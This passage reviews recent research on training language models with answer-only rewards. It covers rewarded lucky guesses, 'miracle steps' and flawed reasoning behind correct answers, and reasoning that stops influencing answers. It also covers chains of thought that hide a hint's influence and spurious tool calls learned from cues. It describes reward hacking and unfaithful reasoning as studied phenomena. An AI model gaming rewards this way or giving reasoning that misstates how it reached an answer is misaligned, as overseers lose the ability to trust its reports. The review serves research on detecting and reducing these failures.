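Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, measured both errors on mathematics problems with a nearly perfect verifier. They took attempts by two models with 30 billion parameters, cut each one off after 90% of its reasoning, and had the model finish it again several times. For short, correct attempts at hard problems, the new endings were right only 74% of the time on average. Many failed attempts led to correct answers when the model finished them again. A wrong new ending shows that the reward depended partly on chance, but it doesn't prove that the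 original answer was a guess, since the last tenth of the reasoning may contain real work.

The discrepancy in both directions was largest for short attempts. When developers give a bonus for short correct answers to save computing, the bonus will therefore tend to reward answers that were correct by luck.

Qian and colleagues then replaced each attempt's reward with the average score of eight new endings. A guess after inconclusive reasoning receives roughly its true success rate, and good reasoning with a bad ending receives partial credit. On the 2026 AIME, one model scored 95.4%, compared with 91.5% with GRPO, and the other scored 90.0%, compared with 89.0%. The method roughly doubles the compute needed to generate attempts. It also can't expose a guess the model wrote down before the cut, because the new endings will probably repeat it.

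### Problems that are too hard

Several 2026 experiments examined how including problems a model can barely solve affects training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted problems by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts. Medium problems helped most. Training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset, so including the hard problems hurt performance.

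The same researchers also trained on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems helped too, but many sharply reduced accuracy, sometimes to below the starting model's. The policy had to move much further from its starting point to earn a high reward on a hard problem. On one geometry problem, which required reasoning from parallel lines and a labelled angle, the model simply wrote 40, and the verifier rewarded it because the answer was correct.

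Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, tracked hard questions, which a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For some of these, the model produced correct answers during training, yet its success rate ended below 10%. These unlearned questions made up 30.2% of the hard questions for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 16.7% for one with 3 billion. The number of hard questions the models did learn was about the same as the number of unlearned ones.

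Chen and colleagues couldn't close the gap by giving the model more correct attempts to learn from. They tried fixing the mix at one correct attempt in eight, using groups of 64, and training directly on correct solutions. Another model rated the reasoning in correct attempts much lower for the questions that stayed unlearned. In one example, the model being trained had to find the volume of a solid region. It described the region as a flat square, calculated an area of 256, multiplied by an eighth without justification, and got 32, the correct answer.

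Chen and colleagues also found that the updates from these questions pointed in directions that had little in common with those from the rest of the training set. Training on other problems doesn't correct the bad volume calculation, which is also no help in solving them. During prolonged training, the reward on some of these questions rose sharply while accuracy on held-out problems fell. That is what one would expect if the model were memorizing particular answers, although the experiment doesn't establish that it was.

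### Agents whose reasoning fades

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models in simple environments, most of which took several turns. One was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Training used one total reward for each whole trajectory. The models had to write their reasoning before each action, but they wrote less and less of it. In Sokoban, their reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 105 after 100 updates and 90 after 200.

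In the bandit task, stock phrases replaced varied reasoning, and performance eventually collapsed. The researchers call this pattern the "Echo Trap". They suspect that reasoning faded in multi-turn tasks because sparse, delayed rewards can't distinguish coherent reasoning from trial and error. They found highly rewarded attempts whose reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there.

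A less worrying explanation for Sokoban is that reasoning did little to improve performance. Agents trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% for agents trained with it, and they did better than the reasoning agents when the puzzle used new symbols. This explanation works less well for the bandit task, where reasoning raised success from 81% to 100% but still shrank from 66 tokens to 18.

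A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), describes a less visible failure called template collapse. The agent's reasoning still varies between attempts, but it depends less and less on the question. To detect this, the researchers calculate which prompt in the batch the model would have been most likely to produce a given piece of reasoning for. As the reasoning becomes generic, the accuracy of this matching falls toward chance. In their runs, matching accuracy fell before task performance did.

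The researchers attribute the collapse to missing signal. When the attempts in a group earn similar rewards, the task contributes little to the update. The KL penalty and any bonus for varied output remain as strong as ever, and they push the same way whatever the question is. To test this explanation, the researchers divided prompts into quarters by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The less the rewards varied, the worse the agent performed and the less its reasoning depended on the prompt.

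### How much information does one reward contain?

These failures might suggest that a single reward at the end contains too little information to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions it contains nearly enough. They start with N recorded trajectories of H steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the records give only the total for each trajectory. A learner fits a model of the step rewards so that its sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, and then uses it to estimate the expected reward of some other policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

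H^(3/2) × √( C × log(M/δ) / N ),

where M is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct. Holding the error fixed therefore takes data in proportion to H³, so twice as many steps may need eight times as many trajectories. That is expensive, but far better than exponential growth.

The difficulty is that errors can cancel. If a model overrates step 3 and underrates step 7 by the same amount, the totals still match. The proof uses the fact that what happens after a given situation doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If many trajectories pass through the same situation, an error made before that point is followed by many different continuations, and it can't cancel against all of them.

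C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded policy did. Suppose the recorded policy takes the right action half the time at each of 20 steps on a grid, and every route passes through the same squares. C is then 2 for a new policy that always acts correctly, although the fully correct sequence appears in only about one in a million recorded trajectories.

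When a language model writes token by token, its situation at each step is the entire text so far, so two attempts that diverge never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of individual steps then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories. If only 1% of recorded attempts are derivations, C is at least 100 for a policy that always derives the answer. If the success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps, C grows exponentially, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest when success is rare.

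The theorem also assumes that the total reward measures what the developer wants. A correct guess and a derivation earn the same total reward, so more data won't separate them. If the developer wants to deduct points for unsound steps, the final-answer reward is no longer the sum of the step rewards and the theorem doesn't apply. It doesn't describe GRPO either, because GRPO never fits a model of step rewards. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process rewards do better in practice, it is likely because of a limitation of current algorithms.

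Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to agents that collect their own data. Their algorithm learns efficiently from outcome rewards under a similar coverage condition. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which an agent that sees only the outcome needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. If the agent gets a reward at each step, roughly d² attempts are enough.

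### Dropping the groups without a signal

*DAPO* introduced *dynamic sampling* to deal with empty groups. The training system discards every group in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and it samples more questions until the batch is full. Adding this to the paper's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling with groups of eight, and a substantial increase in computation.

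Dynamic sampling fills the batch but doesn't make hard questions easier to learn from. At a 1% pass rate, the system must generate about 103 attempts for each group of eight it keeps. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the method mostly discards hard questions and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. It proposes adjusting the number of attempts for each question instead.

There is no reason to expect dynamic sampling to reduce guessing. A group whose only correct answer is a lucky guess still provides a training signal, so the filter keeps it, and guesses still make up 83% of the rewarded attempts in the running example. The filter can even keep more groups from guessable questions. Suppose an agent can derive the answer to each of two questions 1% of the time. If the first answer is impossible to guess, the filter keeps about 8% of that question's groups of eight attempts.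 If the second question has 20 possible answers, the filter keeps 39% of its groups, about five times as many.

RAGEN-2 tested a stricter filter, which prioritizes the prompts whose rewards vary most. With PPO, this raised peak success in Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks by 6.9 points. It also made the reasoning more dependent on the prompt. But in Frozen Lake, where the agent slips at random on ice, the advantage disappeared once 80% or more of the movement was random. The filter can't distinguish variation in reward caused by the agent's actions, which is useful, from variation caused by luck.

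### Starting with easier problems

A *curriculum* trains the agent on problems it can sometimes solve and moves on to harder ones as it improves. In the running example, a developer could first ask for the sum of the squares from 1 to 5, or put the formula in the prompt. If that raises the chance of a derivation from 1% to 50%, guesses fall from 83% to 5% of rewarded attempts, with no change to the verifier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that bringing an unsolved problem within reach creates a nonzero chance of a signal. The proof doesn't guarantee that the signal will reward sound reasoning.

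Curricula restore the training signal in practice. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* describes a tool-using agent with seven billion parameters whose average reward stayed around zero on the full set of problems. After the researchers selected problems to suit its ability, both its reward and its accuracy rose. Another approach is to make the hard problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the agent partway through a known solution and adjusts how much of the solution it supplies. For 98 problems on which a model had scored 0%, *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) added a simpler related problem to each prompt. Average accuracy rose to 46.9%, and the model solved 78 of the problems at least once. These results measure success with help, and a hint that gives away too much could lead the model to copy instead of guess.

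Easy problems may also encourage shortcuts. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the researchers tracked internal features that they associated with different kinds of reasoning. Training on easy problems strengthened the features for answering directly and weakened those for deliberate reasoning, while training on medium problems strengthened the features for both calculation and multi-step reasoning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that prolonged training on hard problems helped a model solve new problems when it had several tries, but lowered its accuracy on a single try as it forgot easier ones.

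A curriculum also can't make every hard question learnable. Chen, He and Zhao broke the questions their model hadn't learned into subproblems and added these to the training set. The model learned the subproblems readily but made little progress on the original questions. Training only on easier questions didn't improve its reasoning on the unlearned ones either. Extra pretraining on 20 billion tokens, before any reinforcement learning, did bring the updates from hard questions more into line with the rest, which suggests that part of the remedy has to come before reinforcement learning begins.

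## Whether final-answer training produces sound reasoning

Training an agent with a verifier that checks only the final answer could still produce sound reasoning. Training favours whatever succeeds most often, so sound reasoning would only need to reach the right answer more often than the alternatives do. Testing whether this happens is hard, because a model can write a valid argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

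### The argument from success rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's attempts at a question by whether the chain of thought is correct, meaning logically accurate and complete. The share of attempts with a correct chain is p. These attempts end in the right answer with probability α, and the others do so with probability β.

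Their main premise, which they call logical coherence, is that α is greater than β. They argue that a model pretrained on a vast amount of text should be more likely to draw the right conclusion from a good argument than from a bad one. They also assume that each group of attempts contains both successes and failures and is large enough for its average reward to match the true success rate, pα + (1 − p)β.

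The rest of the argument repeats the earlier calculation for a sound method competing with a shortcut, with all faulty reasoning in place of the shortcut. If α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive expected advantage, proportional to (1 − p)(α − β), and incorrect reasoning has a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily raises p.

The premise that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than faulty reasoning is easy to satisfy. A correct chain contains no mistakes by definition, so its success rate, α, falls below 1 only when the model gives a wrong answer after a sound derivation, which *FaithRL* (2026) calls an incidental failure. Faulty reasoning would have to reach the correct answer almost every time to do better.

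But β is an average over very different kinds of faulty attempt, which weakens the conclusion. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a question, 300 reason soundly and 285 of those get the right answer. Another 100 use a shortcut that always works, and the remaining 600 are muddled and succeed 30 times. Then α, the success rate of sound attempts, is 95%, and β, the success rate of all the others, is 19%, so the premise that α exceeds β holds. The average success rate is 41.5%, which gives sound reasoning an advantage of +0.535 before normalisation and the shortcut one of +0.585. Both therefore become more common, and muddled attempts become rarer. Once the muddled attempts are gone, the faulty group contains only the shortcut, so β is 100% and the premise is false. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training, but here it closes and then reverses, unless the model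 also learns to stop getting the final answer wrong after sound reasoning.

Even when the theorem applies, it concerns the share of all attempts that reason correctly, and users may care more about how often correct answers come from sound reasoning. If training only filters out failures, p rises as the theorem predicts, but the same share of correct answers to each question still comes from faulty reasoning.

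The proof also applies to properties other than logical correctness. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why chains of thought grow during training. A similar substitution works for any feature that correlates with correct answers, including a spurious cue. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's premise can fail, and that training may then reinforce a bias from pretraining that happens to produce correct answers.

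### Learning a method from easy problems

An advantage for sound reasoning helps little if the model almost never completes a sound derivation. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, using a task simple enough to analyse fully. The prompt lists, in scrambled order, the links of two separate chains of n points, and names a starting point. The model must find the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that end is the correct one.

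Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in a single step. With intermediate steps, a model can solve it by several methods. A model that follows the links forward gets the same reward as one that wanders back and forth along the correct chain for a very long time before finishing in the right place.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a model learns the direct method if enough of its training questions start near the end of a chain. If a fraction c of them start within a fixed distance of the end, then after a training time of order n²/(cε²), each step follows the correct link with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for every starting point on the chain, including those absent from training. But if every training question starts at least a fixed fraction of n from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost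 unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The difference comes from jumps, where the model skips to a point at least two places nearer to or further from the end. After a jump, the symmetry of the task makes either end equally likely, so the reward no longer reflects the quality of the steps. Suppose, to simplify, that each step has a 10% chance of a jump and that an attempt without jumps always ends correctly. The model then succeeds 90.5% of the time from two steps away, but only 50.001% of the time from 100 steps away, where slightly more reliable steps would barely change its success rate.

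The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. After training only on problems at difficulty level 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture of levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. Easy problems also helped in a control experiment that held the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training on very easy problems alone failed. In a version where the relevant variables formed a single chain, they used a language model to classify 100 correct solutions. It classified 98 as using the efficient method, which is to trace the chain back and then calculate forward along it.

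This is good evidence that final-answer rewards can produce sound reasoning. The theorem covers only a one-layer model with simplified attention, which already has a slight preference for following links forward. More importantly, the task offers no good shortcut, since guessing between the two ends succeeds only half the time. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when a shortcut works almost as well as the derivation.

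### When wrong steps earn the reward

Wen's premise compares complete solutions, and it can hold for those while nearly failing for individual steps. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a parity problem. The input is a string of random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a few secret positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model picks positions one at a time and updates a running result. If it picks a wrong position, its final bit is still right half the time. Bu and colleagues call this "inherent reward hacking".

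For complete solutions, α is 1 and β is 1/2, so the premise holds. Now consider only the first pick, with three secret positions among eight and a model that picks three different positions at random. If its first pick is right, the other two complete the secret set once in 21 attempts, and the chance of a reward is

1/21 + (20/21) × 1/2 = 52.4%.

If the first pick is wrong, the chance of a reward is 50%. With six secret positions among 30, a right first pick raises that chance by only about 0.0004 percentage points. An agent needs about four times as many attempts to detect, and so learn from, a difference half as large.

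In an experiment on learning parity with three secret positions among eight, direct training converged at a sample size of 1,600,076. Two curricula each converged at 76. One built up the problem one position at a time, and the other supplied most of the solution at first and gradually withdrew it. After direct training, the model's attention was still spread over wrong positions. The comparison gives the curricula an advantage because their verifier also checks answers to shorter versions of the same secret. Other algorithms could also solve parity far more efficiently than direct training.

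Parity is close to a worst case, because an answer reached through a wrong step is still correct about half the time. On the remainder question, faulty work would produce the correct answer, 14, perhaps one time in 20, so rewarding correct answers better separates sound steps from faulty ones. Yes-or-no questions are much closer to parity.

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general theorem against final-answer training, but the result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that, on the training data, sound reasoning adds nothing to predicting the reward once the shortcut is known. The second is that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Given both, it is unsurprising that training would settle on the shortcut. The theorem doesn't establish how often real training data meet these conditions.

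In a more informative experiment, they changed the rules of 472 competition problems, for example by putting addition before multiplication. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards scored 79% on the original problems and 44% on the altered ones. With process rewards, the same model scored 81% and 73%. The experiment compares two kinds of training, so it can't show whether outcome rewards made the model more brittle than it was before that training.

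### What graders find behind correct answers

Wen and colleagues developed their theorem in response to a puzzle about *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a question gets the right answer. Models trained with RLVR beat their starting models on one attempt, but the starting models often catch up when K is large. Other researchers had inferred that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the starting model's late successes are lucky. They propose *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If D of G attempts qualify,

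CoT-Pass@K = 1 − choose(G − D, K) / choose(G, K),

where choose(n, K) is the number of ways to pick K things from n. Ordinary Pass@K replaces D with the number of correct answers. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct but only one of them reasons correctly, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

An eight-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO recipe scored higher than its starting model on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the starting model's training data predate that competition. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

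Wen and colleagues then repeated the DAPO training themselves and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose steadily, whereas pure filtering would have left it unchanged for each question. The rise supports their case better than the theorem does, but it was slow. After 180 training steps, accuracy on the easier training questions was close to 100%, yet the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the responses. Once every attempt at a question succeeds, training has no signal left to correct the flaws.

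In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 mathematics problems with a final-answer reward. Four annotators studied solutions that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
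| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead there | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that doesn't matter | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

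Some of these are lapses in rigour that a teacher might forgive. Miracle steps are more worrying because the written work doesn't lead to the answer. Mang and colleagues investigated where the answers come from by making the model answer without reasoning and collecting its 64 most likely answers. For problems with miracle steps, the correct answer was among them 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorised some answers during pretraining, although they describe the evidence as correlational.

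The choice of reward affects how often this happens. When Mang and colleagues rewarded the same starting model for the quality of the whole solution, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 in a larger, automatically graded sample. Errors that didn't matter rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

Stronger models made the same kinds of mistake. They were tested on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. The models date from 2025 and the questions were deliberately chosen, so these figures aren't general error rates.

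Estimates also depend heavily on the grading standard. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Advani scored each step from 0 to 1 and called a solution flawed if the average was below 0.8, so one wrong step in four was enough. The study didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), two measures of reasoning quality moved in opposite directions after a half-billion-parameter model was trained on process rewards alone. Its CoT-Pass@1 rose from 0.33 to 0.64, but its score for the validity of its reasoning fell from 0.56 to 0.22.

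### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A grader can find a derivation valid even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Yu and colleagues therefore measured two other properties. *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) is how much the model's answer changes when the experimenter cuts its reasoning short. *Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) is whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

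To calculate causal importance, they keep only the first k of the T tokens of reasoning, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k that it gives its original answer. They then compare this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning, and average over every cut-off point:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1, …, T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are two biased coins, so

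JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose a model working on the remainder question gives 14 a probability of 5% through the first nine-tenths of its reasoning, then finishes the calculation and becomes certain. The causal importance of its reasoning is about 0.77. If the model had been certain of 14 from the start, the causal importance would be 0.

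To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and the sufficiency score is the average over many questions. They call this test permissive because reasoning can pass it with some steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

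Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A model could depend entirely on cancelling the sixes in 16/64, and a reader could follow that step to 1/4, so this invalid reasoning would score well on both. Low causal importance doesn't prove that an answer is unsound, because the model may have done a legitimate calculation internally before writing anything. But it does mean that reading the chain of thought is the wrong way to check how the model reached its answer.

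### Results on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems such as rotating a matrix, counting letters and solving small Sudoku puzzles. They chose tasks that the starting model sometimes solved. Each run used 20,000 examples, eight attempts per question and a reward based on the final answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Tasks that started with high scores tended to finish with high scores, and the correlation between starting and final scores was stronger for sufficiency (0.62) than for causal importance (0.40). Training therefore seems more likely to preserve useful reasoning than to create it.

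Causal importance and sufficiency both increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. But 50 points isn't a firm boundary. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

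Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of the ReasoningGym tasks without written reasoning. To test this, they trained the same model to answer immediately, with all other settings unchanged. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure was high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. Training seems to keep written reasoning in use only when it improves the answer.

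This makes the results less alarming than they seem from the count of 19 tasks. A model that rotates a small matrix correctly without writing down the steps isn't necessarily taking a shortcut, and this experiment didn't test whether such answers fail when conditions change. But the chain of thought can become useless as a record. In one run with Llama 3.2-3B on a number puzzle, the reasoning shrank to the words "reasoning process here", which the model had copied from the instructions.

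The pattern also varied with model size. Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smallest model ended with low scores on most tasks. Sufficiency generally improved with the largest, but causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks. These models are all small by current standards, and each was trained on one narrow task at a time, so the proportions may be quite different for a large model trained on a broad mixture.

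### Showing the model how to reason first

Low scores might mean that the model rarely produces useful reasoning for training to reinforce. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn how to work through the tasks.

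| Worked solutions | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. Both measures kept rising during reinforcement learning, although the reward depended only on the final answer. This fits the earlier results on competing strategies, in which the outcome often depends on how common each strategy is at the start. The worked solutions supplied both a good method and a clear layout, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

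### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

The other remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues rewarded each attempt for either its causal importance or its sufficiency, in addition to its final answer. To save computation, they measured causal importance at only ten points in the reasoning. Rewarding one property generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the final-answer reward alone. On tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, the added reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, since it gives no information about how to solve the task.

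A model might earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, which would let a second model reading it solve the problem from scratch. Yu and colleagues checked for this by also deleting any paraphrase of the question before the second model read the reasoning, and the improvement persisted.

In *CRoS*, a later study by a different group, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) question the causal-importance reward. Cutting reasoning short removes information as well as steps, so a high score may only mean that the answer is sensitive to missing information. They argue that a model can raise its score by writing less informative reasoning, exploring less and correcting itself less.

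They trained Gemma-3-4B on two puzzle tasks and tested it on five others.

| Reward | Accuracy on the two training tasks | Accuracy on five unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Final answer only | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| With causal importance | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| With sufficiency | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| With CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% |

The causal-importance reward reduced accuracy only slightly on the training tasks, consistent with the earlier study, but it left the model less accurate on unseen tasks than it was before training.

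Yu, Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, CRoS, which shuffles the steps instead of deleting them. It measures how much the shuffling lowers the answer's average log-probability, and it ranks only the correct attempts in each group. Chance could easily explain its 3-point lead over the sufficiency reward on 500 test problems, but is a less likely explanation for the 7.6-point loss from the causal-importance reward.

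Shuffling can underrate solutions in which the order of the steps hardly matters. For example, a solution that adds up several costs the model calculated separately scores poorly even if the answer depends on all of those calculations. CRoS also calculates the probabilities with a frozen copy of the starting model, which may rely on the reasoning more or less than the model in training does.

In the same study, the researchers tested whether the model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They inserted hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. After training with CRoS, the model mentioned using the hint in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other methods. Even with CRoS, the chain of thought omitted the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases.

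## Tool calls made for the wrong reason

An agent can also learn shortcuts in its tool use that aren't visible in the final answer. It can run a web search it doesn't need, or run a necessary search but ignore the results and answer from memory. In both cases, it earns the full reward if the answer is correct.

When a search doesn't change the success rate, the reward on average neither encourages nor discourages it. So if an agent learns to search habitually from questions where searching helps, the reward on the remainder question won't remove the habit.

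### Training an agent to search on cue

Yang and colleagues set out to create such a habit deliberately. They call tool use spurious when two conditions hold. One is that a cue in the prompt makes the agent far more likely to call the tool than the question alone would:

π(tool | question, cue) ≫ π(tool | question).

The other is that calling the tool makes a correct answer no more likely. This covers harmless calls as well as damaging ones. They measure the effect of the cue as a difference:

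Δ = rate of tool calls with the cue − rate of tool calls without the cue.

Their training set had 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into a search engine, and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath. Web search helps with the factual questions, and a Python interpreter helps with the mathematics problems. In each run, they attached one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 30 GRPO updates, or about two passes through the data, with 64 questions per update and eight attempts at each question.

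Three of the cues had some connection with searching: the "REFERENCE" tag, a label that imitated an entry in a web index, and an instruction to put the final answer inside a pair of tags. The last is the most realistic, because a developer could accidentally create the same correlation by mixing two datasets with different formatting instructions.

After training with these cues on the factual questions, the agents searched on mathematics problems at the rates below. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that were not in the training data.

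| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without cue | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on GSM8K. The cue had almost no effect on the untrained model, which searched on at most 0.4% of these problems. It also had little effect on models trained on the same questions without any cue, where the increase was at most 1.8 points. So the agents learned the association during training.

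With the web-index label, the agent searched on 40% of the GSM8K problems instead of 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so the needless searches were hard to detect from accuracy alone. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Needless searches can't explain all of that 11.8-point drop, because searching rose by only 9.5 points.

Yang and colleagues also weakened the correlation for the answer-tag instruction by attaching it to some mathematics problems in training. The increase in searching on DeepMath was 21.7 points when 100% of the questions with the cue were factual, 12.1 at 90%, 11.7 at 80%, zero at 70%, 1.4 at 60% and 2.1 at 50%. The results on GSM8K also dropped between 80% and 70%. Counterexamples may work even if needless searches aren't penalised, because training tends to favour the more common of two equally successful options, and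 the untrained model hardly ever searched on mathematics.

The drop between 80% and 70% looks real, since it is much larger than the differences among the weaker correlations. But it is based on one run at each level and a single cue. Yang and colleagues leave open whether other cues or longer training would move the threshold.

### Does competence make agents more vulnerable?

Yang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, with a different result. They attached code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the mathematics problems and tested whether the cues made the agent run Python on factual questions. On Natural Questions, two of the three cues changed the rate of Python use by less than a point. The third, a line that marks a file as a Python script, raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised the untrained model's rate by 3.4 points.

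They then swapped the cues. This table gives the largest increase in needless calls for each combination, across two test sets and three cues.

| Type of cue | Training questions that carried it | Needless tool at test time | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-related | Factual | Web search on mathematics | 39.2 points |
| Code-related | Factual | Web search on mathematics | 3.5 points |
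| Code-related | Mathematical | Python on factual questions | 5.2 points |
| Search-related | Mathematical | Python on factual questions | 2.2 points |

The top two rows use the same training questions and the same tool, so they are good evidence that a cue works better when its meaning fits the tool. An agent seems to learn to search in response to "REFERENCE" much more easily than in response to a notebook header.

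Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of the pattern to the agent's competence. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They infer that an agent associates a cue with a tool only after learning to use that tool reliably, and that more capable agents may therefore be more vulnerable to shortcuts.

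The experiment doesn't establish this, because the tool that the agent learned to use and the one that it didn't also differ in the task, the cues and the test questions, any of which could explain the result. The agent also wasn't clearly more competent at facts than at math. On the final test questions, the untrained model answered about 25% of the factual questions and 58% of the DeepMath problems correctly. After training without a cue, the figures were about 55% and 56%.

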